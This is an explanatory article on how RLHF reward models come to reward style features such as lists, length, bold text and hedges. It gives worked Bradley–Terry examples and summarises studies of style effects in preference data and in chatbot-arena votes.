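# Style preferences in reward models: formatting, hedging, refusal style and citations as stand-ins for quality

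## How a reward model learns to pay for style

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to estimate how good people would find that answer. AI companies and research groups use reward models in the later stages of building a chatbot, when they have a language model that can already respond to questions and want to make it respond in ways people prefer. A language model is a system that produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, so developers collect people's choices between answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use its scores to steer the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

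Good answers often look alike. They may come with headings and lists, take a confident tone, decline dangerous requests in a certain form of words, or cite sources. A reward model fitted to people's choices can end up adding points for these features in themselves, whether or not the answer is correct or does what the user asked. A feature that goes with preferred answers in the data, without itself making an answer correct or useful, is a style correlate. (Not all attention to style is a mistake. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes this stage of training as largely about style in the first place, and readers do want readable answers.)

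### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference data. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers to it, usually written by language models, and picks the better one. Some projects collect longer rankings. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into all its possible pairs. Annotators sometimes also mark how strongly they prefer the winner, but according to Lambert the most common practice is to keep only which answer won. Each comparison is then a single bit, which is the same whether the annotator picked the answer because it was right, because it was easier to read, or because the other one was rude.

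The Bradley–Terry model turns these bits into scores. It is a formula for win probabilities, of the same family as chess ratings. Give answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$; the probability that people prefer A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

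To build the reward model itself, developers usually start from an existing language model rather than from nothing. They attach a small linear layer that reads the model's internal state at the end of the answer and outputs one number, $r(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. Training adjusts the whole thing so that preferred answers $y_c$ outscore rejected answers $y_r$, by minimising this loss over the dataset:

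$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

When both answers in a pair get the same score, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. It falls to about 0.05 if the preferred answer scores three points higher than the other, and rises to about 3.05 if it scores three points lower. The loss depends only on the score gap and the label, so any property of the text that helps predict the label will lower it, whether that property makes an answer good or merely tends to occur in good answers.

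### Putting the scores to work

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-n selection. A developer samples n answers to one prompt from the policy (the language model whose answers the reward model scores) and keeps the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy.

The other use is training. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. PPO is the best-known algorithm for this. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, because they know the score is a proxy and don't want the policy to optimise for it too heavily.

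DPO trains the policy directly on the preferred and rejected pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score with a scaled log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the policy is to write an answer than the starting model was. The policy can therefore still learn style features that correlate with preference in the pairs.

An LLM judge does a similar job, but it is a general language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade answers, and it gives its verdict as text. Developers don't usually train it on comparisons for this purpose, though some groups do train specialised judges. Its preferences therefore come from its earlier training and the wording of the prompt. One widely copied prompt, from the chatbot test MT-Bench, includes instructions to consider depth and level of detail but not to let length influence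 the evaluation, which are hard to follow together. A developer can rewrite such a prompt in a minute, whereas changing what a trained reward model rewards means retraining it or intervening on its scores or internals. Lambert reports that judges tend to trail trained reward models on benchmarks built for reward models. But judges are cheap, and many teams use them to label preference data.

### A preference that no annotator had

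In a hypothetical case, every pair holds one correct and one wrong answer, and the annotators always choose the correct one. The reward model can detect only whether an answer contains a list, not whether it is correct. Correct answers contain a list 70% of the time and wrong answers 40% of the time, independently of each other.

| Which answers contain a list | Share of pairs | What lists reveal about the winner |
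|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Nothing |
| Only the correct one | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | The listed answer won |
| Only the wrong one | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | The listed answer lost |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Nothing |

Let the score be $w$ for an answer with a list and 0 for one without. The average loss is

$$0.42\,[-\ln \sigma(w)] + 0.12\,[-\ln \sigma(-w)] + 0.46 \ln 2.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $w$, because it covers the pairs where lists don't help tell the responses apart. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives $\sigma(w) = 0.42/0.54$, about 0.78, and so $w = \ln(0.42/0.12) = \ln 3.5$, or about 1.25. The model adds this much to the reward for a response with a list, even though no annotator cared about lists.

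This reward model would look moderately competent on fresh data from the same source. It picks the correct answer outright in 42% of pairs and guesses correctly in half of the 46% where it has to guess, for an accuracy of 65%. The weight is also exactly right as a forecast, since someone who could see only the lists should give the answer with a list a 78% chance of being the correct one. The problem arises when the forecast is used as a reward, because adding a list to a wrong answer raises its score by 1.25 without making it correct.

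In this set-up, the weight on lists doesn't shrink as the reward model gets better at spotting errors. Suppose the model has an internal check that passes 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, whatever their formatting. The same arithmetic gives a passed check a weight of ln(0.36/0.16), about 0.81, and leaves the weight on lists at ln 3.5, because a list is still separate evidence about which answer won. A wrong answer with a list then beats a correct answer without one, even when only the correct answer passes the check. If the check instead passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, its weight rises to ln 16, about 2.77. It then outweighs a list whenever the two conflict, but the list still decides pairs in which both answers pass or both fail. Lists would add no information only if the check were perfect.

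Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, give the general form of the problem, drawing on an earlier paper from the same year. They split the features of an answer into core ones, which determine the label, and spurious ones, which don't, and describe two mechanisms by which DPO with a simple (log-linear) policy puts weight on the spurious ones. First, preferred answers may have more of the feature on average; in the list example the difference is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Second, the feature may be equally common in preferred and rejected answers, but its differences within pairs may rise and fall with differences in quality. Some of the weight that belongs on quality then goes to the feature, which is called leakage here. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) restates the result and notes that the average difference has an effect from the first training step. Cancelling that difference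 does not remove the leakage.

Both mechanisms are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting ten times as many pairs from the same source would make the estimate of the weight on lists more precise but would not remove the weight. The result concerns DPO under simplifying assumptions, but a reward model with a linear score has a loss of the same form, and the list example matches the theory.

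### How style preferences get in

The most obvious way a reward model learns to reward a style feature is from annotators who like it. An annotator with a few minutes to compare two long answers on an unfamiliar subject may well choose the neater or more confident one. When that choice is a mistake, better annotation should help, because people with expertise, time and a source to check against should choose tidy wrong answers less often. But some of the preference will remain however carefully annotators check, because people find lists easier to use. That part is a real preference, not a labeling error, and the developer has to decide whether to keep it.

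Another route is the one in the worked example, where the feature correlates with quality. Better annotators would not help here, since those in the example never make a mistake. The problem comes from which answers end up in the pairs. Synthetic data can make this much worse, for example when a strong language model writes every preferred answer and a weaker one writes every rejected answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this biases the entire dataset even if the stronger model really is better every time, because every habit of formatting, length or phrasing that distinguishes the two models then predicts the label. It proposes that in clean preference data, no such feature should be a useful predictor of the label. Existing data can fall well short of that. *UNMASK* (2026) found that length, formatting and refusal wording predicted the preferred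 answer in parts of RewardBench 2, a widely used test set for reward models.

The labels may also come from an LLM judge with its own biases. The reward model learns to match the judge's labels, so if the judge prefers long answers, the reward model will too. A single judge applies the same bias to every pair it labels, whereas human annotators have varied biases, some of which cancel out. Replacing the judge with careful people would remove this source of bias, but improving the human labels in the rest of the dataset would not.

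The base model, the language model from which the developer builds the reward model, also brings leanings from the text it was trained on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of this survives in the reward model. They began with ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing (such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half for the worst. They then looked up where the reward models ranked 263 words that psychologists have coded as expressing agency (success, freedom, ability) or communion (love, family, friendship).

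Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed on the "worst thing" prompts, as expected if the models differ in what they score as good. The effects were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based ones.

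The ten existing models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They took a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, both already tuned to follow instructions, and trained them on the same preference data with the same settings and the standard Bradley–Terry loss. With about 77,000 pairs from a dataset called Skywork, the gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. Runs on a second dataset, with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, suggested that mitigating the difference takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original language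 models, including the versions without instruction tuning, which points to pretraining as the source.

Better annotators cannot stop a reward model from learning style preferences this way. Both reward models in the controlled experiment learned from the same labels, so the labels did not cause the difference between them. More data helps, at least for some pairs of base models.

The experiment measured value-laden words in one-word answers, and nobody has shown in the same way that a preference for lists or hedges passes from base model to reward model. But when Christian and colleagues directly compared the two instruction-tuned language models on the "greatest thing" prompt, the token that most distinguished Gemma was the pair of asterisks that opens bold text, with "Love" ranked just below it. So the models' formatting habits differ before reward training. It is reasonable to guess that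 these differences survive the training, but this has not been shown.

The last route is that the reward model favours text resembling the output of particular language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this in five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the field. They took 2,400 prompts from real chatbot users, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, which gave 4,800 answers from 24 different language models. For each answer $y$ they computed how probable it was under each of ten language models, as a log-probability per byte of text, $s_m$. Fluent, predictable text is probable under all ten, so they subtracted what the other nine had in common:

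$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \text{median of } s \text{ over the other nine models}.$$

A high value means the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of language models in general. They then computed the rank correlation between this value and the reward. If the reward is not sensitive to model style, the correlation should be near zero for all ten.

| Reward model | Mean size of the ten correlations | Correlation for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correlation for its own base model |
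|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | Not among the ten |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The average effect is small, around 1% of the variation in reward ranks, but for single language models it reaches about 14%, which corresponds to the 0.37 in the top row. For all five reward models, the correlation was highest with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though none of them is built on it. The smallest Skywork model gave slightly lower rewards to text typical of its own base. So the effect is not simply the inheritance that Christian and colleagues found. Fein and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training data. If certain models wrote or labelled many of the answers in popular preference datasets, a reward model could learn to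 treat their style as a sign of the preferred answer.

The correlations are weaker evidence of a pure style effect than they look, because the measurement does not hold quality fixed. Answers typical of a stronger model may deserve higher scores. All three Skywork models gave negative correlations to the two Llama 2 chat models, which date from 2023, and this explanation fits that result. But Gemma-3-12b, one of the larger and newer models in the panel, had correlations close to zero for most of the reward models, and the older DeBERTa reward model favoured the Llama 2 style, which quality doesn't explain. A cleaner test would rewrite the same answer in the styles of different models and compare the scores.

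More careful annotators would help if the current ones were choosing a familiar style for its own sake. But if a few models supplied many of the answers that deserved to win, the labels were correct, and the remedy would have to be a different mix of answers in the pairs.

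## Deciding which style preferences to keep

Some of a reward model's style preferences are worth keeping. If a user asks how three phone plans compare on price, data and contract length, a table is easier to use than a paragraph with the same nine facts. A hedge such as "I'm not sure this applies in Scotland" gives the reader information that a confident sentence would leave out. A developer who removed every preference for tables and hedges would make the reward model worse. So calling a style preference a fault requires first deciding what the reward model should prefer.

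### Whether style is part of quality

People disagree about whether a reward model should learn style at all. Lambert argues that it should, because the tone and format of information are crucial to how people learn from it. He gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress, then suggests doing one quick run-through and choosing the one or two points that matter most. The two replies give similar advice, but many people would call the warmer one better.

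Lambert, who sees preference training as largely about style, also describes a separate stage that rewards answers in domains where a program can check them, such as mathematics. On that picture, a reward model that ignored style would have lost much of its purpose. (The picture is less comforting for the many questions that no program can check, where the reward model may be the only thing scoring correctness.)

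Style-controlled rating is based on the opposing view. Analysts of chatbot votes estimate how much features such as length and lists contribute to winning, then rate each chatbot after removing that contribution. The argument is that a developer can get more headings out of a model just by asking for them, and if voters like headings, the model's rating goes up even though its answers are no more accurate. Someone choosing a chatbot for legal questions wants to know which one is right more often, and can ask for headings separately.

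One objection to adjusting for style is that some features win votes because they help, so the adjustment throws away real quality. Lambert's examples show how hard it is to separate style from quality. He contrasts a plain one-sentence answer about sleeping better with a long one full of headings and lists. But the long answer also covers alcohol, morning light, what to do when you can't fall asleep, and when to see a clinician. A person who picks it may like the layout or want the extra advice, and we can't tell which from the label.

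The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because ratings and reward models serve different purposes. An analyst can publish one rating with the style adjustment and one without, but a reward model has to output a single number. If style doesn't affect that number, the policy has no incentive to write readable answers. Style should therefore count for something, but it remains to be decided how much, on which prompts, and what to weigh it against.

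### Writing the target down first

A developer who measures a reward model before setting a target may find that it picks the bulleted version of an answer 80% of the time, but can't tell whether that is too often. The developer can then easily decide that any result is about right. A usable target states, for each feature, when answers should have it, when they shouldn't, who can override the default, and what the feature must never outweigh.

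OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, contains norms of this kind. The October 2025 version includes the following on style.

| Feature | What OpenAI asks for |
|---|---|
| Formatting | Markdown by default, with bold, italics and lists used "judiciously" to help the user scan; a direct answer to a question, not a list of facts |
| Length | Thorough answers without redundant text; short ones for simple factual questions |
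| Uncertainty | Confidence where the model has the information and openness about where it is speculating; no excessive hedging, such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution" |
| Refusals | Usually a brief explanation of why the model can't answer in full, then as much safe help as possible; a plain refusal in some cases, such as when the user states an illicit purpose; never preachy |

A developer would also want a rule for sources, for instance that a cited page must exist and support the claim it is attached to.

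Most of these norms are what OpenAI calls guidelines, the lowest of five levels of authority. Above them, in ascending order, are the user's instructions, the developer's instructions and two levels reserved for OpenAI. Context can override a guideline even without an explicit instruction. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly allows swearing. So under the Spec, the value of a list depends on the prompt. A reward model that adds the same bonus to every answer with a list, as in the earlier worked example, can't match the Spec, whatever the size of the bonus.

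The first version of the document (OpenAI, 2024) handled this more mechanically, with a setting called "interactive". The model would default to Markdown and a chatty style when the setting was on. Otherwise, it would use minimal formatting and output only what was requested, which suits an answer that goes straight into another program.

Targets also change, so it helps to record which version a measurement refers to. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions of the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, though neither summary mentions a change to the rules on formatting or length. OpenAI grades its models on compliance with the Spec and cautions that some of the improvement in newer models is expected, because the Spec changed after the older models were trained.

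A written norm doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In May 2026, seven months after the version that asked for judicious formatting, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.5 Instant model to give "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". An update to an earlier model in March had cut both unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing, so the same model can both hedge too much and sound too confident. The notes don't give the cause in either case, and it may not have been a reward model.

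### Three tests

No target will anticipate every preference that a developer finds. Three questions help with the rest.

*Does the feature serve this prompt and this user?* A table helps a user compare phone plans but would disrupt a bedtime story. Where the answer will appear also matters. In one of the Spec's examples for voice conversations, a user asks what to consider when planning a thirtieth birthday party. OpenAI marks a reply with seven bulleted items as a violation and wants a short overview with an offer of more detail. The same list might be fine on a screen. Answering this question requires reading the prompts, and reasonable people will disagree about some of them. In those cases, it's probably safest to treat the feature as neutral.

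The developer can test whether a preference vanishes when the feature adds nothing to the answer. For a prompt where the feature doesn't help, the developer makes a paired edit, two versions of one answer that differ only in that feature. "Paris is the capital of France" is as useful in plain text as it is under a heading, so the two versions should get about the same score. A gap of 0.2 points would hardly matter, because it means a 55% predicted chance that the version with the heading is preferred, but a gap as large as the bonus for lists in the earlier example would matter a good deal.

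The table of phone plans deserves a higher score than the paragraph with the same content, so matching the content isn't enough to decide which preferences to keep. Some features are also hard to remove without changing the content. Removing "I think" from a guess makes it a stronger claim, and removing a working citation takes away a way to check the answer. So this question suits boilerplate hedges and decorative citations better than informative ones, whose value depends on whether the answer is right and whether the source supports it.

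*Can the feature ever outweigh a difference in correctness, or an explicit instruction?* The Spec has a useful precedent in a passage about models that can't reason privately before they answer. OpenAI ranks a good answer followed by its explanation somewhat above the same reasoning with the answer at the end, and ranks both far above a poor answer. The order matters only between answers of similar quality.

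The word "ever" matters because style bonuses add up. In the earlier example, the more reliable check for errors outweighed a list by about 1.5 points. If headings and citations each added another point, an answer with all three features would win despite failing the check. Testing one feature at a time would miss this. Testing combinations can reveal such failures but can't prove that there are none.

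Correctness should take strict priority over style only for errors that matter to what the user asked. Clear first-aid steps with a wrong date in a footnote are better than an error-free block of text that nobody can follow in an emergency. Somebody has to judge which errors matter, so the target can't be fully mechanical.

A strong style preference can stay if it helps the user and doesn't override correctness or instructions. If it persists where the style adds nothing, it may be worth correcting, though a small preference may not be. The first preferences to fix are those that cause the reward model to score answers that are wrong or don't follow instructions above better ones.

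### A request for two sentences

Suppose a user asks, "In two sentences, why does bread dough rise?" One answer reads: "Yeast ferments sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide. A stretchy network of gluten traps the gas, so the dough expands." The other is a 400-word essay with headings and bullets on yeast, gluten, salt and temperature. Both answers are factually accurate.

The bullets don't serve this user, who asked for two sentences. They might serve a student who asked for a full explanation.

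It is harder to tell whether the reward model favours bullets as such, because the essay also differs from the short reply in length and content, and any of these could explain a high score. The developer also needs to compare the short reply with the same two sentences as bullets, and the essay with the same essay in continuous prose. If the essay scores just as well without its bullets, they don't explain its high score, and correcting for them would still leave the essay scoring above the short reply.

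Both answers are correct, but only the short reply does what the user asked, so it should score higher. Suppose the reward model adds 1.25 points for the essay's bullets and 1 for its length, and subtracts 1.5 for ignoring the limit. The essay then leads by 0.75 points, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 68% predicted chance that people prefer it. Best-of-n selection between these two answers would return the essay every time. The reward model does penalize ignoring the limit, but too little to offset what it adds for bullets and length.

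If the user hadn't asked for two sentences, the essay might deserve to win, or people would at least disagree. Removing the bonus for bullets on every prompt would therefore be a crude fix, because it would also take the bonus from answers that deserve it.

The case is harder if the short reply is wrong, say because it attributes the rise to salt. The target then has to rank correctness against following the instruction. The correct essay seems the better choice, because a user can ask for a shorter version but may never notice an error. A developer whose application has room for only two sentences might reasonably decide otherwise.

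### One target for many users

Even a carefully chosen target will suit some people badly. Suppose 70% of users prefer bullets for a type of question and 30% prefer prose. A reward model fitted to their pooled choices gives bullets an advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. That advantage accurately predicts how the next vote will go, but best-of-n selection between otherwise equal answers picks bullets every time, so the 30% who prefer prose never get it.

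Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, studied how much users' preferences differ, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted on at least 25 comparisons, then correlated each ranking with the one from everybody's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo, the chess system that adjusts ratings a little after each game, and 0.04 with a Bradley–Terry fit. With Bradley–Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that many users have fundamentally different preferences among models.

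The near-zero figure probably overstates this. The users averaged 59 queries each, and the dataset covers 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times if the comparisons were evenly spread. Rankings from so few votes would be noisy even if everyone had the same taste. Elo starts every model at the same rating and adjusts the ratings gradually, which reduces the noise, whereas a plain Bradley–Terry fit can change a lot with a few votes. That could explain much of the gap between the two figures. Comparing rankings from two halves of the same user's votes would help separate taste from noise. The study also measures which models people like, and those preferences may differ because users ask about different subjects.

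*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models using 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of what the particular user wanted from an answer. For each question, the language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met those criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave the matching answers about 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the others about 1.5. The gap was much smaller on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, where the matching answers averaged at least 4.89 and the others 4.30 to 4.72.

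The best scorer, again Gemini-3-Flash, picked the matching answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Reward models in this test received the question and the answers but no information about the user or the criteria. They beat chance partly because what individual users want overlaps with what most people want, and the slightly lower general quality of the rejected answers may also have helped. Ma and colleagues report that style did not help identify the right choice. The result therefore shows that a reward model can fail to identify what a particular user wants, but it is only indirect evidence about style.

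Together, the two studies make it likely that users prefer different styles, but they don't show how much those preferences vary. One response is to let users choose. OpenAI already lets ChatGPT users pick a base style and tone, and adjust warmth and emoji use. A reward model can only take these choices into account if it receives them along with the prompt. But adding information about the user may make its judgements worse. Ma and colleagues found that this happened when they gave standard reward models a user's raw history, which they attributed to the models never having trained on such input. Developers would therefore probably have to include users' style settings in the preference data.

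## Measuring style in votes and preference data

A reward model learns whatever predicts its labels, so a developer can look for style preferences in the labels before training the model. The simplest method is to take the pairs in which only one answer has a feature, such as a list, and count how often that answer won. The other pairs are ignored, as in the worked example.

### Counting the pairs that differ

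Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this count on 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the dataset Christian and colleagues used in their experiment on inherited values. They had GPT-4o mark which answers were lists and which contained jargon. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it won 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon.

Such a share converts directly into a Bradley–Terry weight. For lists, the weight is ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. A reward model with list formatting as its only input would learn to add about 0.64 points for lists, roughly half the bonus in the worked example. The weight for jargon is only about 0.18 and could easily be noise. If 500 pairs differed on jargon, the 95% interval around its 54.4% share would run from about 50% to 59%. An audit should therefore give the number of differing pairs next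 to each share.

The audit's feature labels may be biased because the prompt told GPT-4o which answer was chosen and which was rejected. This probably does little harm for lists, which are easy to recognise. But identifying jargon takes judgement, and GPT-4o might judge a phrase differently in an answer labelled as chosen. Hiding the outcome and shuffling the answers would remove this problem with very little extra work.

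The same prompts included questions about whether the user wanted a list and whether the request was technical. A developer can use the answers to split the count. If lists win 65% of the time even when nobody needs one, the preference is a much better candidate for correction than if they win only when users asked for them.

Counting each source of data separately also helps. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the Skywork labels as human preferences, but Skywork combines several datasets. According to *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the rejected answers in one of them, OffsetBias, are high-quality text deliberately constructed to be incorrect. Those labels reflect how the pairs were built rather than what readers liked, so a preference for lists in OffsetBias may need a different remedy from a preference for lists in human votes.

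### Adding style to the regression

Counting takes no account of which language model wrote each answer. If stronger models use more lists, then lists will win often even if no voter cares about them. Style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, tries to separate the two. LMSYS was the group behind the site at the time. It started from the usual Bradley–Terry regression, which rates language models from their wins and losses, and added terms for style:

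$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the ratings of the models that wrote the two answers, $z_f$ is the difference between the answers on style feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight on that difference. Fitting the ratings and weights together gives each model a rating adjusted for these style differences. Without the style terms, the formula gives the ordinary rating.

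LMSYS used four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. It measured each difference relative to the total for the two answers,

$$z_f = \text{standardise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right),$$

where standardising puts the result on a scale whose unit is one standard deviation across all the votes. The division matters because 20 extra tokens are trivial in a long answer and large in a short one. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 before standardising, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

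The length coefficient in 2024 was 0.249. If two models have equal ratings and their answers have the same formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other therefore has a σ(0.249) chance of winning, or about 56%. Converting this into an actual difference in length requires the size of the standard deviation. If it were 0.3, an answer one standard deviation longer would be nearly twice as long as the other.

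The formatting coefficients were far smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. But when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times as large. With the style adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In a later analysis, Arena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, added emoji count and tone to its style features. A Gemini model sorted the tone of each answer into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. These win rates don't account for which model wrote the answer. In the regression, controlling for all the style features lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and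 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7.

### A small arena in October 2026

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the regression to a new set of chatbots. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model, and people compared the chatbots blind, at a conference and online. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting. Huang and colleagues excluded answers that used web search, because search results and citations change an answer's style. That left 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second.

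| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round (95% interval) | RSI Arena, second round (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

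The two new length coefficients correspond to win probabilities of 54% and 60% for an answer one standard deviation longer. The data don't show that voters cared less about length than in 2024 and then cared more. The 2024 value lies inside both intervals, and the difference between the two rounds, 0.225, has a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.48 if the rounds are independent, which includes zero. The units may also differ, since each arena's standard deviation depends on its own mix of chatbots. In the first round of RSI Arena, one chatbot's median answer was 61 tokens and another's was 519, so a standard deviation there may be a larger difference in length than in Chatbot Arena.

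For lists, however, both intervals lie entirely above the 2024 value. The coefficient for bold fell from 0.223 to about zero between rounds, which probably reflects the difficulty of separating four related features with about a thousand votes more than any change in taste.

Length appears to matter much more in a simple count of votes than in the regression. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, rising from 57% where the two answers were of similar length to 81% where one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. When the regression includes the chatbots' ratings, it attributes much of this advantage to them, because some chatbots consistently wrote longer answers and also won more.

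Controlling for style erased the lead that NVIDIA's own chatbot, included as a reference, held over the best agent-trained one. The first-round ratings were 1,182 and 1,161 before the adjustment, and 1,094 and 1,095 after it. Across the ten agent-trained chatbots, the adjusted ratings still correlated with median answer length at 0.72, only slightly below the 0.78 before adjustment. This can happen because the regression estimates the length coefficient from how votes change when a chatbot's answers are longer or shorter than usual. If a chatbot loses votes because it is always brief, some of that loss can stay in its rating.

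### The French votes

The compar:IA arena has far more votes. The French government launched it publicly in October 2024, and it works much like Chatbot Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) used 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner from its July 2026 release. They reconstructed the text each voter could see when they voted, since 11% of the conversations continued after the vote. Their formatting analysis covers 137,113 votes on 116 models.

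They measured bold, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji, as well as length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. For the last of these they relied mainly on the moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, which is the share of distinct words within a 50-word window that slides along the text. (The plain share of distinct words falls as a text gets longer, so it partly measures length.)

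The regression has the same form as LMSYS's, with a rating for every model, but the style differences are not relative ones. Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the raw difference, so 520 tokens against 500 counts the same as 40 against 20. Their coefficients therefore can't go in the same table as the others. They report how much the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival:

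| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety (MATTR) | | | +16.8% |

These effects are modest. Raising the odds by 11% turns an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning, and raising them by 16.8% turns it into about 54%. The last column uses the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. The smaller sample doesn't explain why bold has a smaller effect there, because the effect on those same votes was +20.4% before the regression included length and language.

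The estimates for bold and vocabulary variety were the most robust when Zilinskas and colleagues changed the specification. Their 95% intervals are 8.8% to 13.6% for bold and 14.9% to 18.9% for variety. Variety is nearly unrelated to length in these data. The estimate for variety may still reflect a preference for specific or technical content rather than for varied words, although it remained at +13.3% when they excluded capitalised words as a rough way of removing names. Readability added little.

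The results differ greatly between situations, which the averages don't show. In the formatting-only regression, bold was associated with 30% higher odds when users voted after a single exchange, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after a longer conversation. The figure for variety hardly changed. The difference for bold may arise because people rely on visible structure when they know little else about a model. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of conversations may differ in many other ways.

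Bold also had its highest estimates for advice (+39%) and summaries (+35%), while its estimate for translations was negative (−12%, though the interval includes zero). Code blocks went with more wins on coding requests and fewer on writing requests. A simple keyword rule sorted the prompts into these tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern fits a target in which the value of formatting depends on the prompt. Similarly, an extra standard deviation of length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6% higher odds among longer ones, as expected if very short answers often leave something out.

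Adjusting for formatting alone changed the overall ranking little (the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.985), but some well-known models moved a long way. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models had moved by at least ten places. The public leaderboard uses its own style control for length and formatting. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

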